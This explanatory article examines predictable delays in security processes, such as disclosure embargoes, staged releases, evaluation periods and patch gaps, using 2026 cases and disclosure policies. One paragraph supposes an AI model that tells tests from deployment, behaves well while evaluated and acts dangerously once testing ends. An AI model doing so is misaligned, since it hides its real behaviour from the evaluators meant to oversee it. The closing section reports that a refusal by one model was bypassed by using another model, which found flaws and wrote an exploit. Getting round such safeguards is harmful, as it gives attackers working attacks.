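# Predictable Delays in AI Safety Processes and the Attacks That Can Be Timed to Them

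## What a procedural window is

A procedural window is a period in which the rules or routine of a safety process prevent some defenders from acting against an existing danger. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a mail server on 1 March and reports it privately to the developer. The developer needs six weeks to write and test a fix, and everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to keep it secret until then. On 20 March a criminal gang independently finds the same flaw and starts breaking into servers. The firms that run those servers could unplug them or watch them more closely if they knew about the flaw, but they don't find out until the middle of April.

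Real cases can look much like this from the outside. Jones (2026), in *Citrix NetScaler exploitation began days before public notification*, reported that attackers were already exploiting a flaw in a widely used network appliance when the public first heard of it. But a vendor sometimes first learns of a flaw because its customers are under attack, so attacks that precede the notice do not prove that anyone was keeping a secret.

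This kind of secrecy, called a disclosure embargo, is the oldest and best-documented type of procedural window. Three others matter for AI. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to selected users first and to wider groups later, so defenders outside the first group have to wait for a tool they could use. An evaluation period is the time set aside to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before deciding on its use. A response delay lasts from the first sign of an incident until responders have contained it and notified the people affected.

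A procedural window is related to an older and broader idea, the "window of exposure" that Schneier (2000) described in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. That window stays open until the vendor has patched a flaw and users have installed the patch. Schneier pictured it as the area under a curve of risk over time. He thought it could shrink if fewer people knew how to attack or if the fix came out faster, but he doubted that either approach would work well because no central authority controls the window's size or shape. Later that year, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, turned a similar picture into a life cycle and compared it with reports of actual break-ins.

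A procedural window is the part of Schneier's window that somebody controls. A company, a coordinator or a government wrote the rule that opens it and can change that rule. But because the delay follows a rule, an attacker can predict it.

### What does not count

A security flaw creates a procedural window only once a safety process has begun and its rules are holding the defenders back. While only the attacker knows of the flaw, it is a plain zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before any fix exists. *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* (Markovic, 2026) described a suspected Chinese espionage group that used a flaw in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage virtual servers, for months before the patch. The procedural window covers only the part of that period when the vendor knew of the flaw and customers did not, which could be most of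 it or hardly any.

Slowness that no rule requires is different from a procedural delay. One of the flaws that Arbaugh and colleagues studied was in phf, a small program that shipped with common web servers. Its discoverer published the details in February 1996, and advisories with corrections followed within weeks. Reported break-ins did not climb until August, and they continued until November 1998. The researchers mainly blamed poor upkeep, because administrators had not installed the correction. However, some organisations require testing before they install a patch, and a firm that patches on a fixed day each month also builds in a wait. The time these practices add to the patch gap (the time between the release of a fix and its installation by users) is procedural. Delays caused by forgetfulness often last longer, but it is harder to plan an attack around them.

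A procedural window also resembles a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first. For example, a program might check that a user may open a file, and an attacker might swap the file for another before the program opens it. Both involve a gap between a check and an act. In a race condition, the gap is inside the code, usually lasts a fraction of a second, and disappears when a programmer rewrites a few lines. Procedural windows arise between people and organisations and last hours or months. They usually serve a purpose, so closing them has drawbacks.

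### The life of a flaw

In the tidy version, a flaw passes through six steps.

| Step | What happens | Procedural windows at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | A developer ships a product with the error in it | An evaluation period comes just before this step |
| Found | A researcher, the vendor's own staff or an attacker notices the flaw | A staged release influences who gets here first, if the model is good at finding flaws |
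| Reported | The finder tells the vendor or a coordinator | The disclosure embargo begins |
| Fixed | The vendor writes and tests a patch | The embargo usually continues |
| Published | The vendor, the finder or both issue an advisory | The embargo ends and the patch gap begins, if the fix came out the same day |
| Fix installed | Each user applies the patch | The patch gap ends for that user |

The response delay has no fixed place in this order. It starts when defenders see the first sign of an attack, which can happen any time after an attacker finds the flaw. The evaluation period is also hard to place. Arbaugh and colleagues count a flaw as existing only once somebody might deploy the product, which excludes internal testing. For an AI model, that convention may start the count too late, because a model under test is already running on somebody's machines.

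"Flaw" also needs a broader meaning when the product is an AI model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. By that definition, a prompt that gets weapon-making instructions out of a chatbot is a flaw, even if all the code works as intended.

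Real flaws do not always follow this order. Arbaugh and colleagues hold that a flaw's creation, discovery and first disclosure to someone else must happen in sequence, but that later events can happen in any order. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) covers 312 cases, in which the fix came before disclosure in 268 (86%) and after it in 19 (6%). *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an October 2026 case in which six Linux flaws became public before any fix had been merged into the code, one of them with a working exploit that gave an attacker full control of the machine.

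### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Most disclosure embargoes are part of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which finders report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish it later, by an agreed or fixed date. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) contrasts CVD with two older practices. In direct disclosure, the finder and the vendor negotiate in private and may never tell anyone else. In full disclosure, the finder publishes immediately, possibly without telling the vendor. Full disclosure still happens. According to SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026), someone using the name "bikini" released attack code for at least 15 products in June 2026 without telling the vendors, and attackers were already using at least two of the flaws.

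*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) is the standard description of who does what. It comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such cases since 1988. A finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter, usually the same person, tells the vendor. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against its other reports, and writes a fix, which the reporter may then confirm. The vendor and reporter publish only after these steps, and the deployers, the organisations that run the software, then install the fix. Some deployers hear about the flaw before publication, but most do not. Those who don't are the "some defenders" in the definition, because during an embargo the vendor can work on the flaw while the people it exposes can do nothing about it.

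A coordinator is a third party that relays information between the other parties. CERT/CC recommends one when the reporter is new to the process or short of time, when the parties disagree (for instance, over extending a deadline), and above all when a flaw affects many vendors. A flaw in a shared software library needs one fix, which many companies then have to ship, while a flaw in a communications protocol may need a separate fix from every company that implements it. Someone then has to make sure those fixes are ready at about the same time.

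Disclosure deadlines exist partly to put pressure on vendors. Schneier complained in 2000 about vendors who ignored the problems people reported to them, and a publication date that the vendor cannot move gives it a reason to hurry. Deadlines also limit how long a flaw has to stay secret. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners warn that malicious actors may find the same flaw independently, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. They don't insist on a number of days and say the period can be fixed, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation. Periods are getting shorter, and *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero, Google's flaw-hunting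 team, is due to reach 30 days in January 2028. But CERT/CC warns that telling the public about a problem without telling them what to do about it can give attackers the advantage.

### Attack time against response time

Whether a window does any harm depends on a comparison of times. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, trace the comparison to Winn Schwartau, who proposed it in 1999 under the name of time-based security. Schwartau explains it with jewellery shops and bank vaults:

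P > D + R

P is how long the protection holds, which is also how long an attack needs to succeed. D is how long defenders take to detect the attack, and R is how long they take to respond. If P > D + R, defenders stop the attack before it finishes.

In a hypothetical example, an intruder needs six hours to copy a company's customer database, and an alarm goes off after one. The engineers can cut the intruder off in two hours, but company rules require them to get approval from a manager, who works from nine to five, before taking the database offline. An intruder who starts at ten in the morning sets off the alarm at eleven, while the manager is at work, and loses access at one. P is 6 and D + R is 3, so the intruder is cut off before finishing the copy. An intruder who starts at seven in the evening sets off the alarm at eight, but the engineers have to wait until nine the next morning for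 approval. They finish at eleven, ten hours after the intruder has left with the data. The wait for approval has raised R from 2 hours to 15, although the database, the alarm and the engineers are the same.

Schwartau is more pessimistic and sets P to zero, because nobody can measure how long a network's defences will hold. The network is then exposed for D + R. He mentions that notifying the right person can take as long as 64 hours, which is also the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

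There is little field data to test this against. Farhang and Grossklags went through 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database and found an exact detection time for only 150 of them, with an average of 198 days. Only five incidents had an exact figure for how long the thieves took to get data out. Four of those five also had a usable detection time, and in all four the theft came before detection, but that is far too few cases to generalise from.

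The comparison also applies loosely to embargoes, where P is the time an outsider needs to find the flaw and build an attack, and D + R is the time until users have the fix. P depends on who else is looking for the flaw and what tools they have. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, relayed Melissa Hathaway's warning that AI models can now find exploitable flaws on their own at unprecedented speed. If she is right, P is falling for everyone, and an embargo that was safe a few years ago may no longer be safe.

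### Falling inside a window, and timing an attack to it

To exploit a window, an attacker needs a usable flaw or capability and must attack while defenders are still slow or unable to respond. A gang that finds a flaw on day 40 of a 60-day embargo and needs three weeks to build a reliable attack will finish after the embargo ends, although it may still succeed against customers who have not installed the fix.

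An attacker can benefit from a window without knowing that it exists. The gang in the mail-server example had never heard of the researcher's report, and its attack happened to fall inside the embargo. Timing an attack to a window also requires knowing the schedule. In the database example, ignoring weekends, the theft succeeds if it starts between 4 p.m. and 5 a.m., which is 13 hours out of 24. An intruder who picks a starting hour at random therefore succeeds slightly more than half the time, while one who knows the manager's hours can succeed every time.

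It can be hard to tell from the outside whether someone timed an act to a procedural window or hit it by chance. In February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome hijacked his own plane and landed it in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning. The Swiss Air Force provided no escort because it did not operate before eight on weekdays, during lunch breaks or at weekends. Farhang and Grossklags use the case to illustrate an excessive reaction time. Someone who knew those hours could have planned around them, but nothing in their paper's account indicates that the co-pilot did. A single landing is consistent with both explanations, and telling them apart would require a cluster of incidents in the closed hours or some record of the planning.

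Schedules also differ in how visible they are. Office hours and launch dates are often public, but whether an embargo's schedule is public depends on who found the flaw. If the finder publishes the usual length but not the date of the report, a gang can know how long an embargo would last without knowing that one has begun. Researchers cannot easily find out afterwards either. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) gathered open records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation, and none of the records gave the date the vendor received a report. For 59 of the flaws, the evidence of exploitation was older than the evidence of a fix. Without the report dates, researchers cannot tell from the open records how many of those attacks happened during an embargo, let alone how many were timed to it.

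### The possible adversaries

Adversaries differ in skill and money, but for this purpose the important difference is what they know about the schedule. Criminals mostly know what everyone knows: holidays, patch days, the text of an advisory. Many of them may not need more. In all three cases that Arbaugh and colleagues examined, patches were available at least a month before victims reported break-ins, and the large waves came after someone had automated the attack. (Those were flaws of the 1990s, and the victims chose whether to report.)

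States have the resources to find their own flaws and use them quietly, as the group behind the vCenter attacks appears to have done. They can also spy on the people who handle reports. Insiders know things that outsiders can't look up, such as who is on call on a given night and which decisions need a signature. The partners and large customers on early-notice lists, who hear of a flaw before the public does, are in the strongest position because they may learn from a single message both what the flaw is and when it will be made public. Even if they are all honest, an attacker who can read one recipient's mail learns the same information.

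The remaining candidate is an AI model under test. A model that could distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave well during the evaluation and dangerously afterwards. It would need some cue that testing had ended, but not a leaked schedule. Unlike an attacker who acts while the window is open, the model would gain by waiting until it closed.

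## Secrecy before a fix exists: the disclosure embargo

During an embargo, people go on using software that somebody else knows to be unsafe. The case for keeping them in the dark depends on four claims:

- Few other people will find the flaw in the meantime.
- Those who already know about it will keep quiet.
- The vendor will use the time to write and test a fix.
- Publishing without a fix would do more harm than waiting.

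Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, stresses that early publication could let attackers break in while users have no patch to install. It also wants embargoes kept short, typically under 30 days, and the details shared only with people essential to the fix.

For a long time, it seemed unlikely that someone else would find the same vulnerability before it was fixed. Anthropic (2026), in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, conceded that many disclosure norms, including its own, relied on this assumption, and said that it no longer holds.

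### The chance of a second finder

Researchers were independently finding the same flaws long before AI. A flaw in Microsoft Windows in 2009 had at least six independent finders, including people at Adobe, Fortinet and CERT/CC, according to jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026). That count includes only those who reported the flaw, so it would leave out anyone who found it and used it to break into computers.

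AI models make such collisions more likely because many people now use the same few tools to examine the same code. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI had paid for. Some weeks later, while the flaw was still secret, researchers at Google's security company Wiz independently found it and a second flaw. They had also used GPT-5.6 Sol, among other tools, as Constantin reported in *PHP2Shell* (2026). Calif said it had used only generally available models, so an attacker could have had the same help. But it also said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model, which would rule out many attackers.

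Other evidence is patchy. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had flagged patterns matching four of six flaws that developers later fixed in dnsmasq, a small networking program. Aisle, an AI security company, gave small, cheap models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased as discoveries by its Mythos model. All eight models it tried detected the best-known flaw, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. As jericho.blog admits, this was a shortcut, because Aisle already knew which code to examine and an attacker would first have to find it among millions of lines.

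Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. Clemens Lang of Red Hat told oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source software, that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws within embargo periods. A seller of AI security tools objected that it had sent about a dozen reports to one project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer (2026), who quoted both messages in a reply to the list, trusted Lang's experience more and pointed out that overloaded maintainers often don't answer.

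In April 2026 the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a bug that let anyone complete a purchase at an online shop for free, because the shop's server accepted payment confirmations without checking their signature. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

To see what such numbers mean for the length of an embargo, suppose that new finders turn up independently of each other at a steady average rate of r per day. The chance that at least one of them turns up during an embargo of T days is then

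1 − exp(−rT)

The table applies this to three rates. The first, one rediscovery per 1,000 days, is an illustrative figure for a flaw that few people are looking for. The second, one per 60 days, is roughly the PHP case, where one other team found the flaw in about two months, though a single event is weak evidence for any rate. The third comes from the payment bug, which had ten further reports in 42 days.

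| Length of embargo | One per 1,000 days | One per 60 days | Ten per 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1% | 1.7% | 21% |
| 5 days | 0.5% | 8% | 70% |
| 30 days | 3.0% | 39% | over 99% |
| 90 days | 8.6% | 78% | over 99% |

At one rediscovery per 1,000 days, shortening the embargo from 90 days to 30 removes about two-thirds of the risk of rediscovery. At the payment bug's rate, it removes almost none, because somebody else will almost certainly find the bug either way. But it does shorten the exposure. The next finder arrives after 4.2 days on average, so the exposure lasts about 86 days under a 90-day embargo and 26 days under a 30-day one. The embargo would have to end in about five hours to get the chance of rediscovery below 5%.

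The payment bug is too extreme a case to base a general policy on. It was an obvious mistake on a live website, and Anand probably wrote about it because it was surprising that eleven people found it. All ten later finders also reported the bug, so the rate covers only people who meant no harm, and nobody knows how many others found it and kept quiet. If there were one silent attacker for every twenty honest reporters (a made-up ratio), the chance that an attacker found the bug would be 66% in 90 days, 30% in 30 days and 6% in five. On that assumption, a shorter embargo would make an attack much less likely after all.

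The steady rate is also a simplification. Anand quotes a triage worker who describes waves of near-identical reports within days of an AI-assisted find. When people find the same flaw so close together, much of the danger comes in the first week, and cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 does not reduce that early danger.

### Keeping the secret

An attacker can also learn of a flaw from the people handling it. Inside one company, a report may pass through developers, the security team, their managers and the lawyers. jericho.blog puts the total at a couple of dozen people or more, and each additional company adds about as many again. If each company had a 2% chance of leaking the flaw (again a made-up figure), it would stay secret 96% of the time with two companies and 67% of the time with twenty.

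Many slips are mistakes. In 2023 Phoenix Technologies, which makes the software that starts a PC, published its advisory on a set of flaws called LogoFAIL eight days before the agreed date. Other vendors don't care much about the schedule. The OpenBSD project published its fixes for KRACK, a weakness in Wi-Fi encryption, without waiting for everyone else.

The embargo on Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux flaws that together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, failed within hours. Hyunwoo Kim reported the flaws to the Linux kernel's security team at the end of April 2026, and Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of them nine hours after Kim did. The developers then followed their usual practice of fixing the code in public without mentioning that the change matters for security. On 7 May, Kim and the groups that package Linux for users agreed to keep the details secret for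 five more days. The same day, someone using the name SiCk published a working exploit for one of the flaws, and Kim released the rest of the details. No Linux distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

The Dirty Frag embargo ended because half of the secret was already public. SiCk (2026), who broke the embargo, explained in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that the exploit came from reading the public fix, after another researcher had drawn attention to it, and that nobody inside the embargo had been in contact. James (2026), a developer of Gentoo Linux, thanked SiCk for correcting the record. The Decoder reported instead that third parties had broken the embargo by discovering the same class of flaw independently. A second finder, Chen, did discover Dirty Frag almost at once, but reported it properly and did not end the embargo.

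That arrangement was deliberate. Openwall, which runs the private mailing list for Linux distributors, considers it fairly reasonable to keep details secret a little longer when a fix is public but its importance is not obvious. This relies on nobody noticing what the fix is for, which becomes less likely as attackers get better at reading fixes.

Early-notice lists carry a different risk, because each message can reveal both a flaw and its publication date. An intruder who can read the mail of one company on such a list learns of a new flaw every few weeks, so they will soon have another to exploit after users patch one. They also know how long each flaw will stay useful.

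Microsoft runs the best-known early-warning list, the Active Protections Program. Since 2008 it has told member security companies about flaws shortly before releasing its monthly patches, so that their products can recognise attacks from the day the patches come out. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement, after attack code for a flaw in Windows Remote Desktop had appeared online.

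In July 2025 the programme again came under suspicion of leaking. On 8 July Microsoft published fixes for two flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing server. It later said the first attempts to exploit them came on 7 July and blamed three groups based in China. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a member of the programme, told Reuters that members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the programme had leaked.

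The dates are consistent with a leak but don't prove one. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin that May, so anyone who followed the contest knew there was a flaw to look for. In August, according to Bloomberg, Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government.

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours. In effect, the rule adds a government to every embargo it covers, usually long before a fix exists. In its *Digital Defense Report* for 2022, Microsoft said that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the rule's first full year, which is an inference from timing. The duty falls on the maker of the affected product, so on its face it would not oblige a Chinese antivirus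 company to pass on a SharePoint flaw it had heard about from Microsoft, although officials could presumably ask.

The PHP flaws stayed secret for about two months, then leaked one day before the planned disclosure, as Poireault reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026). By then, those who knew about them included PHP's maintainers, OpenAI, two research firms, the internet company Cloudflare and several governments. How the details got out is unclear. Attackers may have known of a flaw even earlier, since Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the fix. Someone may have passed the details on privately, or an attacker may have found a flaw independently, and the attempts would look the same either way.

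### Whether vendors use the time

Some vendors plainly miss disclosure deadlines. Serious flaws that Anthropic reported more than 90 days ago are still not public, although its own policy set a 90-day limit. It is now giving the maintainers another 30 days. That reflects badly on the deadline as well as on the maintainers, because a vendor who sees one deadline pass without consequences has less reason to respect the next.

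Other vendors have more reports than they can handle. The number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) puts this at more than double the total for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July monthly release. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. A vendor with a queue that long might leave a report untouched for most of the embargo and then fix the flaw in two days.

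Secrecy can slow the work on a fix. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates flaw reports for several large open-source projects, told oss-security that an embargo confines the work to a few overloaded specialists when a wider community could help. Developers on those projects also want to use public AI services to write fixes, but this sends details of the secret flaw to a third party's computers. Bachmeyer concludes that an embargo can lengthen the period it is meant to cover.

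But rushing a fix can also do harm, because even a fix that is written quickly takes time to test. In one week of November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency, and Hendrix and Faler report a suspicion that hurried patches were to blame.

The PHP embargo is a better argument for the practice. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, maintainers, researchers and security companies spent the two months fixing the flaws and preparing protections that they could switch on at disclosure. It is less clear whether they needed all that time.

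### When the details come out first

The harm from publishing without a fix depends partly on whether users can protect themselves another way. After the Dirty Frag details came out, administrators could switch off the affected parts of the kernel, but doing so disabled the encrypted connections that relied on them. Administrators with no such connections could make the change in minutes, while those who ran a company's remote-access network had to choose between losing those connections and staying exposed.

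PHP's users had the cruder option of taking systems offline. The cyber security agencies of the EU and Britain advised this after the leak, and many organisations did it before the fix came out on 21 October. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, reported on 22 October that Japan's banks had gone offline. Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. On 28 October, however, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and that one victim was a network linked to the US government.

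The leak therefore had some benefit. Attempts had been under way since 17 October, and the owners of the targeted servers had no reason to unplug anything until the news got out. If defenders had noticed those attempts at the time, the case for continued secrecy would have been weak.

The leak also came at about the least harmful moment, because the fix was nearly ready. If the same details had come out in August, website owners would have had to choose between taking their sites offline for weeks and leaving them exposed for that long. The PHP case therefore supports an embargo for as long as it takes to write a fix, but gives much weaker support for continuing it after that.

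### The deadlines of 2026

Project Zero announced the strictest of the new policies on 13 November. Since 2021 it had followed a rule called "90 + 30". A vendor had up to 90 days to fix a flaw, and Project Zero then held back the details for another 30 days so that users could install the fix. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this rule, and Project Zero now publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

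If a vendor releases a fix on day 80, its users now have until day 90 before the details come out, compared with day 110 under the old rule. Silvanovich thinks they lose little, because attackers can work out a flaw from its fix almost at once, and the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. The single deadline also suits a team that reports many more flaws than before, because staff no longer have to argue with vendors about whether a bug is really fixed before they know when to publish.

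Even if 90 days is too long, cutting the deadline to 30 immediately could cause problems. Project Zero asked the vendors that receive most of its reports, and they worried that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also expected strict deadlines to lead staff to fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of worse ones that had no deadline. Some vendors might give up on a deadline they could not meet. The gradual schedule is a compromise, and Silvanovich still sees a short-term but shrinking benefit in delay.

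The policy ignores severity. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much damage it can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. This seems too strong, since attackers presumably search hardest for the most valuable flaws. Even if attackers were equally likely to find any flaw, a serious one would harm users more, which is a reason both to hurry the fix and to fear early publication. But Project Zero says it only reports flaws with substantial severity, so a sliding scale based on severity would make less difference to it than to a team that reports everything.

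A few exceptions remain. Flaws that attackers are already using fall under a separate Google policy. Project Zero may publish early if the details are already public, and will if the vendor asks. It has also allowed more time in rare cases such as Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws.

Three days after Project Zero, Anthropic also announced a shorter limit for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. The limit will drop from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for all others. If a maintainer does not answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

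Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic still allows users time to install a fix, and will wait 30 days after the patch (previously 45) before it publishes full technical details. It also leaves more room to negotiate a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The limit for flaws under active attack stays at seven days. The policy does not cover AI-found flaws that no human has reviewed. To make the shorter limits easier to meet, Anthropic promises to send guidance with each report, include a patch or workaround where it can, and agree on a pace before it sends a project a large batch of reports.

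Both policies set a limit, and the maintainer organises the work inside it. OpenAI's plan of October 2026 is mostly about the work itself. In June 2025, in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, OpenAI had expected complex AI-found bugs to need more time, and it still names no number of days. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, described the five stages, which OpenAI drew from the PHP response:

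1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix. They test it partly by having AI models look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations hear about the flaw early. A hosting company might test a workaround, for example, while a security company writes rules to block attacks.
3. Governments join. For PHP these included the White House and CISA.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
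5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

When maintainers decide who gets early notice, they consider whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each participant receives only what its job requires, so one company might get a list of signs that an attack has taken place while another gets a working exploit.

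The plan makes early notice more useful but also makes leaks more likely. Until the patch is released, more people learn of the flaw at every stage after the first, and OpenAI admits that even limited details can give a flaw away. It would revisit the schedule if the flaw leaked, attackers started using it, a public patch revealed it or work on the fix stalled. That is sensible, but it only helps if somebody notices these events. Many well-informed people took part in the PHP response, and attempts at exploitation still began four days before the fix. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how long embargoes should last and how to weigh wide notice against the risk of a leak.

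### Treating AI-found flaws as public

Some maintainers would drop the embargo for flaws that an AI model found. Stanley (2026) started this debate on oss-security on 28 April with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He wrote that he was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find such a flaw again, and to stop pretending that secrecy had a point. He also feared that AI companies train their models on users' conversations. If so, a model that helped a maintainer with a secret flaw might later reveal it to other users.

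Stanley gave more practical reasons the next day. His projects were receiving so many reports that handling them all in private led to accidents, which broke embargoes before distributors had enough warning. He also argued that opening the reports at once would let more people help with the fixes. In a reply, Allard (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, a long-standing Linux developer, who said more bluntly that embargoes "now play against security". Allard thought embargoes had always worked against security. In May Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed to similar moves by the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used programs that look up internet addresses.

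Bachmeyer put the argument most carefully. A maintainer who receives an AI-found flaw can't know who else has run the same tool and said nothing. If secrecy slows the fix and may protect nobody, it is prudent to refuse the embargo and fix the flaw quickly in public. This is a reasonable argument about odds, but the formula above shows where it can fail. At one rediscovery per 1,000 days, the chance that anyone else finds the flaw during a week of secrecy is 0.7%, while publication makes it certain that attackers can read about it. The argument holds only if the rediscovery rate is high or the embargo adds a lot of delay. Both may be true of a popular project that receives many reports, but an AI model's involvement does not establish either.

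Stanley himself passed on three objections from colleagues. Some business contracts with AI companies forbid training on the customer's data. New data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than his projects' 90-day maximum. And AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find the flaw with one amounts to saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. The cost objection weakens as models get cheaper, and Stanley did not expect the six-month delay to last either.

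The seller of AI tools who had doubted the duplicates objected on the list that going public puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers. Lucas Holt, another participant, thought that anyone who publishes a flaw found by AI should at least supply a possible patch.

Red Hat has defended coordination more broadly. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argued that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process that depends on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (2026) makes a similar case. After someone finds a flaw, specialists still have to check that it is real, judge its effects, write a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves. Maintainers, distributors and operators need clear information and enough time. Publishing a raw report on the day it arrives skips most of these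 steps.

The two camps disagree less in practice than they seem to. Red Hat already prefers embargoes of under 30 days, and Stanley ended by telling his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary and to be careful with public AI services when they could not avoid one. Both positions leave room for judging each flaw separately. Secrecy gains little if anyone can rent the tool that found the flaw and a volunteer can write the fix in an afternoon. A flaw in a processor or a communications protocol may need simultaneous changes from dozens of companies, and publishing it early would expose users who have no fix and may have no workaround. Unfortunately, coordinating those changes also means that more people have to know about the flaw in advance.

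## What attackers learn from fixes, notices and rumours

An embargo normally ends when the vendor releases a fix, but the fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Anyone who has the old and new versions of a program can compare them. If the only change is a line that rejects names longer than 64 characters, the old version presumably mishandled long names, and an attacker can look for computers that still run it. With open-source software the comparison takes seconds, because developers publish each change as they make it. Vendors of closed software release only the finished program, which is harder to read, but an attacker can still work out what changed.

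The patch gap therefore starts when the embargo ends. Everyone can now get the fix, but those who haven't installed it face attackers who no longer need to find the flaw themselves.

In open-source projects the two windows often overlap. Developers put a fix in the public code for review days before the release that ordinary users install. In the meantime, attackers can read the fix, but most users can't install it yet. The Dirty Frag embargo failed during such an overlap.

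### From a fix to an attack

Himanshu Anand, the analyst who reported the online-shop payment bug, used a language model to help him write an attack based on several security patches for React, a popular framework for building websites. He downloaded the code changes after the patches came out and had a working attack in 30 minutes. Experienced engineers used to need days for the same job, according to The Decoder.

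Anand is not a typical attacker, since his team reached the final of the DEF CON hacking competition three times in a row. He also knew that the changes were security patches, so he didn't have to pick them out from hundreds of routine ones. It is unclear how much of the speed came from the model rather than from Anand.

In August 2026 somebody may have done the same thing automatically. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had received a private report of a flaw in cohttp, a web server library for the OCaml programming language. The flaw, a path traversal, let a visitor fetch files from outside the folder that the server was supposed to share. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes how he quietly made the proposed fix public so that more people could check it. About ten minutes later, his own website was receiving requests that attempted path traversal.

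Madhavapeddy concluded that automated watchers monitor public code for fixes. That is plausible, but path traversal is an old trick that scanners constantly try on web servers. Counting such requests on ordinary days would help show whether the timing was a coincidence.

Madhavapeddy released the corrected version on 22 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff*, dates the public fix to 14 August, which would have given attackers about eight days to read it before the release. (Cornelißen dates the release to 28 August, but Madhavapeddy announced it on 22 August.) Neither release date suggests that he was slow. He considers a week or two reasonable for a release in normal times.

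### How much a rumour gives away

Madhavapeddy also wanted to know what an attacker could have done before the fix was public. Without studying the details, he asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to examine how the library tidied up file paths. The model refused because of its security safeguards. He then gave the job to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, which found several related flaws. His agent also wrote a working attack against a test server on his machine in under a minute.

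He concluded that a rumour of a flaw is now enough. He thinks a question on a mailing list or an odd change in a neglected part of a project could set off somebody else's agent.

He knew slightly more than "rumour" suggests. He knew which library had the flaw, roughly what type of flaw it was, and that it was real. Someone who had heard only that Linux had a problem would have millions of lines of code to search. Fable's refusal made little difference, because another model did what Fable had refused to do.

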